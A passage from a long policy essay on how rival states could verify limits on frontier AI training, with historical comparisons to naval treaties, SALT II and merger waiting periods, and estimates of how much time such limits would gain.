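Approval is the hardest to check fully. Inspectors can easily confirm that a developer had permission and was running the approved weights. But a developer also breaks the rules if it leaves a bad test result out of its application, and inspectors may not know that the test took place. A missing result would be much easier to notice if developers had to register each test with the reviewer before running it.

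## Can rival states verify each other's training runs?

Inspectors inside a company can usually rely on the law of the country where it operates. But if China or the United States wanted to check whether the other was keeping to a limit on training runs, the state under inspection would control the buildings, chips, staff and courts. It could refuse entry, alter records and imprison an engineer who talked. If that state's government wanted to exceed the limit, the company and the police would help hide the breach.

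The inspected state also has reasons to fear the inspectors. An inspector could copy a model's weights onto a pocket-sized drive, since the weights of a model with 200 billion parameters take up only about 400 gigabytes. A monitoring device could also steal secrets or sabotage the chips. The inspectors therefore have to establish whether the state complied while learning almost nothing else.

Yonadav Shavit proposed an early design for verifying training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights. Developers would keep enough records to show how their declared training had produced those weights, and inspectors would check the snapshots against the records. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

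Later work adds other sources of evidence, partly because a hostile state might tamper with the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking that a state's declarations are true and checking that they are complete. Inspectors have to count the chips, learn what the declared ones are doing and search for undeclared ones. A state that wants to cheat will target the weakest of these checks. For example, if inspectors would catch 99 per cent of false training records but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, the state will hide a data centre.

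### Counting the chips

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit, with its location, the type of chip and any serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, so that inspectors could watch. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

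Inspectors would follow new chips from the factories that make the memory and processors, through testing and packaging, to a registered data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If the number of chips leaving the factories matches the number in the register, nobody has diverted a large quantity on the way. This tracking could start soon because so few companies make the essential equipment, which is hard to smuggle. According to Mint, one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

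The chips already sold are a bigger problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Public information links 15.7 million of them to a particular company. Another 1.12 million are counted in China's total without a named owner, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

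The company in the earlier example needed 145 days to train a frontier model on 100,000 chips. A million similar chips could do it in about two weeks if one owner kept them all in one place. They probably have many owners, but a register can't establish that. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips throughout the chips' working lives. This would be much easier for new chips than for those sold before anyone kept records.

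### Inspecting the data centres

Inspectors in a registered data centre can count the chips, examine the cables and install tamper-evident cameras to establish that the declared equipment is there and that nobody has moved it. For medium-sized training runs, Scher and colleagues would require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could not take storage devices out.

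Verifying training runs needs little new technology, but inspectors can't tell what a chip is calculating by looking at it. If they can't find out by other means, the draft agreement requires the owner to switch the chips off and the inspectors to make sure they stay off. Switching off a data centre is expensive, but it gives the agreement a fallback that works even if every more sophisticated check fails.

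### Re-running part of a training run

Inspectors can check what the chips did by repeating some of the work. Suppose a developer declares a run and divides it into 1,000 equal segments. It saves a copy of the model at the start and end of each segment, along with the code and data used in between. The developer gives inspectors a hash of every copy before they choose which segments to repeat, so it can't change the records later.

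The inspectors then pick some segments at random. For each one, they load the starting copy, repeat the training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The two may differ slightly because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so both sides have to agree in advance how large a difference is acceptable.

Neither state would trust the other's computers to verify a training run, so Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" whose chips the inspectors supply and guard. The inspected state would control the building around the cluster and everything that leaves it, which might be only the word "pass" or "fail".

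If k of the N segments are false and the inspectors re-run n of them, their chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one false segment, this simplifies to n/N. The table gives the chances for a run of 1,000 segments, assuming that a re-run always exposes a false one.

| False segments | 10 re-run | 50 re-run | 100 re-run | 300 re-run |
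|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 50 | 40% | 93% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 65% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If only one of a training run's 1,000 segments has a false record, the inspectors will usually miss it, and they would have to re-run 950 segments for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. But one false record can hide only a thousandth of the run. A developer that used 5 per cent of the declared run for secret work would have to falsify about 50 segments, and the inspectors would need to re-run only 57 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

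Re-running 57 segments of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run takes 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would keep a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips busy for more than two years. If the developer divides the same run into 10,000 shorter segments, the inspectors need to re-run 59 of them, which takes less than three months, but the developer has to store ten times as many copies. A full training copy takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 2.4 terabytes for a model with 200 billion parameters, so 10,000 copies would fill 24 petabytes.

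The sampling calculation is straightforward, but the test of each segment is not yet secure. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fabricate records that pass a re-run without doing the training, and the tests to detect such fabrications still need work. A successful check also shows only that the declared run took place. The developer could have used the same chips for something else during hours when it declared them idle, or while it claimed the run was going slowly.

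### Measuring power

Power sensors could reveal this extra work. A sensor on a chip or server rack records how much electricity the hardware uses, and analysts compare this with what the declared work should need. Baker and colleagues describe three warning signs: the declared work seems unnecessarily slow, the chips use too much power for it, or the pattern of power use looks wrong.

It is hard for inspectors to know how efficient the declared work should be. If a developer runs its chips at 40 per cent of full speed but convinces inspectors that 35 per cent is the best it can do, it can hide an eighth of its computing, equivalent to 12,500 chips in a data centre of 100,000.

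Researchers are still testing the method on a small scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, including episodes of training hidden within work declared as serving a model to users. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips. Fitting a sensor to each of the world's 20.2 million chips would require manufacturing on a huge scale. One sensor per rack of 72 chips would reduce the number of sensors to about 280,000, but the measurements would be less precise.

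### Watching the network

During training, chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model, so the traffic between them contains evidence of what they are doing. A device called a network tap can copy some of this traffic for inspectors to compare with the declared work. Large discrepancies would suggest a false declaration or an undeclared job.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust. The device would provide raw evidence about known clusters, but it would not help find hidden ones or determine whether the declared work was allowed.

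A tap at the edge of a cluster captures less traffic than taps between individual chips. But tapping between chips, the most thorough option, would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects them, some of which they build into the same package as the chip. Encryption is another obstacle, because the inspected state would have to give the tap a key, and anyone who obtained that key could also read the traffic.

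### Asking the chip to certify its work

In attestation, the chip itself produces the evidence. Secure boot restricts the chip to approved system software, which can use a secret key inside the chip to sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a particular model. If the hardware is secure, this is the most precise evidence available, because inspectors don't have to infer the chip's activity from its power use or traffic.

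A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties combine encrypted information without revealing it to each other. A developer could supply a model, a foreign government could supply secret test questions, and both would receive only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

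Chips would be much harder to secure against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues point out that a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security component in 2020. American and Chinese inspectors might also distrust each other's chips, because the manufacturer could have hidden a weakness in the design. Manufacturers can't usually repair a hardware fault after production, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

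According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, current confidential computing on AI chips doesn't support work spread across several chips, and attestation still needs research before regulators could rely on it.

### Slowing the connections

Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Running a finished model generally requires much less communication between chips than training does, so Scher and colleagues would let inspectors require slow connections. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing the model or its data.

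Suppose groups of chips are training a model with 200 billion parameters, and each update takes two bytes per parameter, or 400 gigabytes in total. Sending one update over a connection of 25 gigabits a second takes 128 seconds. If each training step needs ten seconds of calculation, a run that exchanges updates after every step takes about 14 times as long.

But if the groups exchange updates only once every hundred steps, the delay adds just 13 per cent. Training this way can be less efficient, but researchers are improving the method, which makes slow connections less of a barrier. So a limit on connections is useful alongside other checks, but on its own it is weak evidence that nobody is training a model.

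### Looking for undeclared chips

These checks can only help at data centres the inspectors know about. Large ones are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling. The table combines the findings of *How to Catch a GPU* with the time each site would need for the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| H100-class chips | Power | Visible signs | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling and power equipment | 145 days |
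| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hotel or supermarket | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 400 years |

Satellite images can reveal sites of about 10,000 chips because the cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from that one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and states may be able to hide larger ones by disguising them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

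Electricity records would narrow the search if the state or its power company shared them. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, of which the US government has identified 137. The records can show which buildings are worth inspecting, but not whether they contain AI chips.

Decentralised training, which splits a training run across small, distant sites, makes verification harder. A hundred containers with 100 chips each have the computing power of a 10,000-chip site, but none looks unusual from above.

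Spreading out also burdens the violator, though, because every site needs chips, power, maintenance and people who might talk. If each of 100 sites had an independent 3 per cent chance of discovery in a year, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The chances would not be independent, however, because one government would be protecting all the sites. But under the 16-chip limit, a single undeclared container would be a breach, so inspectors wouldn't have to find the others or show what they were doing together. Scher and colleagues' research restrictions would also cover decentralised training.

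Intelligence agencies can look for such projects without the other state's permission, by recruiting informants, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. Frontier projects have involved many potential sources. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding those at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a state could use a smaller, more closely watched team.

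Intelligence gathering is available now, but its findings are hard to use in a dispute. A government that learns of a secret data centre from an informant may be unable to show its evidence without exposing the informant, but it can use the tip to request an inspection of the building. Whistleblower programmes can provide evidence more openly, but a hostile government could stop people from reporting unless staff regularly meet foreign inspectors in private.

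### How long would it take to prepare?

Experts disagree about whether states could start verifying an agreement now. In Mint, Eichengreen and his co-authors argue that a worldwide pause on frontier training is feasible. They estimate that a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to train a model well beyond today's best, and would have to persuade the world that all those chips were being used for something else. They concede that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough census of existing chips.

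In July 2026, Scher and colleagues repeated their view that their draft would be technically sufficient today. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They think states could eventually verify compliance in six largely independent ways. But they expect that a state could get around the chip features, network taps and power sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence would need relatively little preparation, and nobody knows how reliable they would be.

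These positions conflict less than they seem, because they assume different levels of disruption. Scher and colleagues can start without secure hardware because they would station inspectors at the chips and switch off anything they couldn't check. Baker and colleagues want to let advanced AI development continue while keeping its details secret, which requires much better technology.

Locating the largest data centres might take days or weeks, and the draft allows 120 days for the full inventory. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that hardware secure enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Fitting it to existing chips might take another one or two years, if inspectors had already tracked those chips. Less secure versions could be ready within months.

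*How to Catch a GPU* also considers today's methods sufficient for known chips and new production, and expects the search for hidden chips to fail first as smaller clusters become dangerous. But it doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A technically adequate inspection could still fail if the host state delayed it for a week.

Governments could begin registering chips and tracking new production while engineers test the sensors and secure hardware. Millions more untracked chips would enter circulation if governments waited for perfect devices, but relying on weak ones too early would give both sides false confidence.

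### Which limits could states check?

States could most easily verify a cap on very large training runs, because such runs occupy many chips for months. With a reasonably complete register of clusters, inspectors could ask for the records of every large one and re-run samples of the recorded training. They would be less confident in verifying a lower cap, because smaller hidden sites could exceed it.

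A budget for total computation is harder to verify, but verification is still feasible if the agreement tolerates errors. Power measurements accurate to within 10 per cent could reliably detect a company that used twice its budget, but not one that exceeded it by 5 per cent. A required split of computation between customers and research would be even harder to verify. Sensors may distinguish training from running a finished model, but a model answering a customer's question looks much like one answering a researcher's.

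Rival states would need secure tests as well as checks on training to approve each generation of models. A foreign reviewer could test a declared model in a trusted cluster and receive only the results. But the tests would not reveal a better model that the developer kept back, so the agreement would also need a way to find undeclared training.

Breaking a waiting period before internal use leaves even fewer traces, because the model already exists and using it may take few chips. If a country with a million declared chips secretly used 1,000 of them to run a waiting model for AI research, it would be using 0.1 per cent of its computing, well within the error of any proposed power measurement. AI Futures Project's nine-month rule depends on auditors who can see what a model is doing, but a rival government is unlikely to give them access to conversations about its most advanced research.

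Secure hardware might eventually make a waiting period verifiable. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could encrypt a model's weights so that only monitored chips could decrypt them. Inspectors would then need to check only those chips to see whether the model had been run. The developer would have to encrypt the weights during training, since an unencrypted copy made beforehand would defeat the check.

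Violations of limits on research ideas leave the least evidence. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese officials use interviews, track where researchers work, and place auditors in organisations likely to do forbidden research. These measures could expose a large programme but might miss a small group that develops an idea on paper and tests it on a few chips.

Algorithmic advances would also weaken the checks on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about sevenfold. Another advance of that size would let a hidden site of 10,000 chips match the example run in about seven months instead of four years, with no new chips, buildings or power lines that others could detect.

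## Have limits on succession been enforced in other fields?

In 1922 five naval powers limited how often they could replace their battleships, and in 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union limited how many new types of missile each could introduce. American law also makes companies wait before they complete large mergers. Each rule depended on a definition, and governments and companies tested how much that definition allowed, as AI developers might.

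### The battleship holiday

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building expensive new battleships. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), barred them from starting any capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) for ten years from 12 November 1921, with a few exceptions. After that, a navy could start building a ship's replacement 17 years after the old ship was completed, and could replace the old ship after 20 years.

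The treaty also capped each ship at 35,000 tons and set a total for each fleet. Together with the minimum age, these caps limited how fast a navy could replace its ships. A fleet of 525,000 tons had room for 15 ships of the maximum size, so if each served for 20 years, the navy could replace one every 16 months on average.

| Navy | Total tonnage | Ships of 35,000 tons | Average interval between replacements |
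|---|---|---|---|
| United States, British Empire | 525,000 each | 15 | 16 months |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 27 months |
| France, Italy | 175,000 each | 5 | 48 months |

The schedule listed the ships each navy could build and scrap, year by year. When a new ship was complete, the navy had to start disabling the old one, then finish scrapping it within 18 months.

The negotiators also foresaw that navies might upgrade old ships instead of replacing them. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to each ship. With minor exceptions, it could not change the side armour or the size, number or general mounting of the main guns. Britain and the United States still argued over whether raising the guns' elevation to extend their range broke this rule. Lawmakers face the same difficulty when they try to define a "substantial modification" of an AI model.

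The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each navy had to tell the others when it authorised, started and completed a replacement, and give the ship's displacement and main dimensions. These notices were enough to enforce the holiday, because a battleship took about three years to build in a shipyard that foreign observers could watch. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, extended the holiday to the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan started no battleships from the beginning of 1923 to the end of 1936.

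After the 1922 treaty limited capital ships, the major navies competed in cruisers instead. The treaty defined a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with a gun larger than 8 inches. A cruiser at exactly those limits therefore did not count toward any fleet total and could be replaced at any age, and the navies built many of them. Eight years later, the London treaty capped cruisers with 8-inch guns at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. A computation threshold for AI models could similarly encourage developers to build many models just below it.

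Navies also gave false displacement figures. The treaty counted "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Observers couldn't measure this by watching a ship at sea, so they relied largely on its owner's figure. Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they displaced about 11,500. The British reportedly discovered the excess when one of the cruisers, the *Gorizia*, went into dry dock at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

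Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, although the finished ships were well over 10,000. It also designed them to take 8-inch guns in place of their original 6.1-inch guns, and made the switch after the treaties expired. Even an accurate description of the ships as built would have understated what they could become. An accurate review of an AI model would likewise understate what the model could become if its developer can later remove its safeguards or train it further.

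The treaty also gave navies more freedom with aircraft carriers. It classed existing carriers as experimental, so navies could replace them at any age. They could also convert some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into carriers. Carriers displaced battleships as the most important warships of the Second World War. The treaty had successfully limited the number of battleships, but that number became a worse measure of naval power.

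Any of the five governments in the Washington Naval Treaty could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936. Japan, which wanted a fleet as large as Britain's or America's, gave notice in December 1934. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. That November Japan started building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons.

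### One new missile each

SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), let the United States and the Soviet Union each test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from every type tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than 5 per cent in any of four measurements:

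- length
- largest diameter
- launch-weight
- throw-weight (the weight of the warheads, the equipment that releases them and any decoys)

The baseline was fixed, as in a cumulative test for AI models, so a country couldn't avoid the limit through a series of small changes.

Engineers could adjust the one permitted new missile while they developed it. After its 25th launch, or its last launch before deployment if that came first, each measurement had to stay within 5 per cent of its value at that point. During the 12 launches before then, the measurements could not vary by more than 10 per cent. An AI rule could likewise let a developer improve a model freely during testing, then measure any later gains against the version that went into use.

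In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24 and declared it as its one permitted new type. Early the next year it began testing the SS-25, which it described as a modernised version of the SS-13, a 1960s missile. According to The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight 50 per cent above the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

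American estimates were often too imprecise for a 5 per cent test. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* cites reports that estimates of the volume of existing Soviet missiles were uncertain by about 10 per cent. If estimates of throw-weight were equally uncertain, a measured gain of 50 per cent could have been a true gain of as little as 23 per cent (1.35/1.10 ≈ 1.23). That would still have broken the rule, but the same error could easily have hidden a smaller breach.

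SALT II also barred either side from testing an existing type of missile with a single warhead that weighed less than half the throw-weight, since the spare capacity could carry more warheads. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) argued that if the SS-25 really was a modified SS-13, it broke this rule instead. A limit on AI succession could similarly require a developer that called a model an update to show that the extra training was small enough for an update.

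Encryption made the dispute harder to settle. A test missile radioed performance data, called telemetry, to the ground on 40 to 60 channels, and each side listened to the other's tests. Soviet engineers had encrypted some channels since the mid-1970s and reportedly encrypted many more from about 1981. American officials said the encryption was most extensive on the SS-25, the missile whose measurements mattered most.

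SALT II barred the encryption of telemetry from missile tests only when it impeded verification. *SALT Shakers* explains that both sides wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and that a more precise rule would have revealed American intelligence capabilities. For several years, US negotiators had orders not to mention telemetry. Because the rule was imprecise, the Soviet Union could insist that its encryption was legal, and American officials conceded that deciding how much was too much was a "judgment call". An AI agreement would be easier to enforce if it listed the records that inspectors must receive.

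The two governments discussed such complaints in a joint commission, but neither could overrule the other. Although the US Senate never ratified SALT II, President Reagan said the United States would not undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and he continued this policy after the treaty was due to expire at the end of 1985. In 1986 he announced that the United States would exceed the treaty's numerical limits, citing Soviet violations. His defence secretary said the Soviet Union had deployed 72 SS-25s by then.

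Time's *A report on arms infractions* records that the Soviet Union accused the United States in turn of planning two new missiles, the MX and the Midgetman. American officials replied that the Midgetman broke no rule because it was far from its first flight test. SALT II let both countries design as many missiles as they liked. An AI limit that applies only at release would leave a similar gap.

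### Thirty days before a merger

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing most mergers above a certain value. They must then wait 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is offering shareholders cash for their shares (a cash tender offer), according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). If officials do nothing in that time, the companies may complete the deal.

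Officials who need more time can issue a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then usually have to wait until 30 days after they have supplied everything, so answering slowly delays the merger. If they notify the agencies on 1 March, receive a second request on 31 March and finish answering it on 31 August, they can complete the merger on 30 September unless officials persuade a court to stop them.

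Amodei's proposed waiting period for AI models is similar to the one for mergers. But an AI developer could keep improving its new model and earning money from older ones while it waited, so it would have less reason to answer questions quickly than companies that can't merge until they answer.

Merging companies commit gun-jumping when they combine their operations before the legally required waiting period ends. *Record $5.6 Million Penalty for 'Gun-Jumping' Violation* (Leckerman and Cheema, 2025) reports that three oil producers agreed in January 2025 to pay a record $5.6 million to settle such a case. Their purchase agreement required the company being sold to get the buyers' approval for every expense above $250,000, according to *FTC Imposes Record Fine on Texas Energy Companies for Gun Jumping* (Jones Day, 2025). The government argued that this effectively gave the buyers control of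 daily operations. The companies removed the buyers' early control rights in October 2021, after regulators issued a "second request" for more information, but the penalty came more than three years later. With a delay that long, a developer that broke an AI waiting period could train many successors before being penalized.

In a July 2026 case, the FTC alleged that the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences had arranged to buy JC Medical from Genesis MedTech for $115 million plus later payments, just below the $119.5 million reporting threshold. Edwards agreed at the same time to invest $25 million in Genesis, which the FTC said raised the deal's true value above the threshold. The day after the purchase, Edwards tried to buy JC Medical's only competitor. Edwards and Genesis agreed to pay $12 million in total but denied wrongdoing.

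*The FTC's Largest-Ever Penalty for HSR Act Violations*, by the law firm Honigman, cites the anti-avoidance regulation for merger filings, under which officials must look at the substance of a transaction instead of the form that companies chose in order to avoid filing. An AI law could apply the same principle to a developer that split one advance into several small models.

Officials found the alleged breach partly by luck. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtains record US$12 million penalty* reports that it came to light while they were investigating another merger. The penalty was also modest. Davis Polk's *FTC secures record-breaking fines for failure to file HSR* calculates that the companies could have faced more than $38 million at the maximum of $53,088 a day, although Chambers gives the daily maximum as $54,540. Either daily maximum is about 0.04 per cent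 of a day's revenue for an AI company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds the naval treaty relevant because it set numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet built. But the paper considers START, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear forces, perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on training computation. Scher and colleagues cite the naval treaty's list of the individual ships that each navy had to scrap.

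They also disagree about how a limit should end. Scher and colleagues' draft has no fixed end date, but Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time the fastest frontier data centre took to build. But Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI, partly because of the naval treaty's "relative success". That argument seems weak, since Japan's notice ended that treaty for all five powers.

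Ships and missiles were also much easier to monitor than AI models. A shipyard or a test flight is visible from outside, whereas a developer can change a model's weights in a closed data centre within days. Even so, according to *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, American analysts needed about two years after the Soviet Union first tested its SS-19 missile, from early 1973 to early 1975, to estimate its size and throw-weight confidently. A developer that finished a model every two months would produce 12 in that time.

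It was also easier to confirm that a forbidden weapon was gone. A navy that broke up a battleship would have needed years to build another, but a developer can delete a model from its servers and keep a copy on a small drive.

Merger law is closer to a domestic AI limit because it applies to companies and courts can enforce it. But a merger involves at least two companies, which usually leave contracts, payments and other records that investigators can compare. A developer that uses a model in its own research before the waiting period ends may leave evidence only in its own logs. Courts can sometimes order a company to sell a business it should not have bought, but they can't undo what researchers learned from using a model too early.

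## How much time would a limit gain, and could it be lost again?

Even if every developer obeyed a limit, the time gained would depend on what drives progress. Delaying the use of new models in AI research would gain little time if progress came mostly from people and money. After the limit ended, developers could also make up some of the lost time by using chips and methods that had accumulated while it was in force.

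### Slowing early progress or late progress

AI Futures Project has modelled both its required split of computation and its nine-month rule. In its simulation of the split, the requirement starts when companies reach "Automated Coder", the point at which they would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Capability research then effectively gets 10 per cent of a company's computation, counting spillovers from safety research. When the group published the proposals, its members' median forecasts for Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. The group used two sets of assumptions about the underlying pace, the median estimates of its members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

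The published results are charts of capability over time, with no figure for the delay in months. The main conclusion is that the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the split while models are relatively weak, and slower progress once they are strong.

A simpler example shows why. Suppose AI has five equal steps to go. The first takes 12 months, and each completed step doubles the speed of research. The split halves that speed throughout. Under the nine-month rule, researchers can use only models at least nine months old.

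| Step | No limit (months) | Split of computation (months) | Nine-month rule (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 23.25 | 46.5 | 36 |

The nine-month rule doesn't affect the first step, because the model in use is already old enough. During the second step, researchers have to keep using that model for nine months, in which time they complete three quarters of the work. They then finish the last quarter in six weeks with the newer model.

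In this example the split gains 23 months, but 12 come during the first step and only about two during the last two steps. The nine-month rule gains 13 months, five of them during the last two steps. The totals depend on the made-up assumption that the split halves research speed, but the pattern would be similar with other numbers. A constant percentage cut adds the most months to the slowest steps, while a fixed lag slows research most when a lot of progress would otherwise happen in nine months.

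Shorter waits gain much less time. Using AI Futures Project's latest model, Gould and Bostock find that their 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to every new AI model. Each of the first 14 days of waiting adds about 2.6 days of delay, and each of the next 46 adds about 1.9. At the lower rate, a company would have to wait about six months after each AI model to delay superintelligence by a year, and longer if the gains kept shrinking.

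Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 km/h. For the sake of argument, he assumes six more generations after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six full 14-day waits would add 84 days, and Gould and Bostock's figure is lower still because research continues during each wait.

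### How strongly does AI speed up AI research?

These estimates depend on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI. Suppose each step requires h times as much research as the last, because the easy improvements run out, and each completed step makes research s times as fast. Then

time for the next step = time for the last step × h/s

If h is 1.5 and s is 2, each step takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the first step takes 12 months, even an endless series of steps would take only 48 months in total, unless something else, such as a shortage of chips, slowed progress. If s is only 1.2, each step takes 25 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI is helping. In a July note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

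The best public evidence so far is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

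That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Part of Anthropic's speed-up may have been catching up with rivals that sped up earlier. Anthropic's own figure was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it added newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement.

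The cause is harder to establish than the speed. If progress accelerates while spending stays on trend, s is probably larger than h. If spending accelerated too, the extra money could be the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Besides training computation, money buys staff, data and experiments, which can explain little of the acceleration if METR's estimate is right.

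Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR and is much more worried, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. METR says that even the researchers who saw the redacted evidence, both its own and Anthropic's, were very uncertain how to combine it, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

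Naam's strongest evidence comes from real work inside companies. He calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, which would delay the forecasts by less than two years if the length of real tasks doubled every four months, but in Naam's data it grows much more slowly.

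These figures are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run research alone, but they don't contradict METR's main finding. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, and an assistant can be very useful even if it needs a new instruction every 16 minutes. It is hard to say how useful. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated their gains.

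Anthropic's public position is between the two. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish noted METR's conclusions that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own and that development could by default accelerate further. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, thinks nobody knows what happens when there is far more AI talent than computation, and that progress might stall for lack of chips or might "go vertical".

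AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in response to METR's findings. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. If Lifland is right, few slow early steps remain, and a constant split of computation would gain less time than it would have a few years ago.

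### What a limit would do if the feedback is weak

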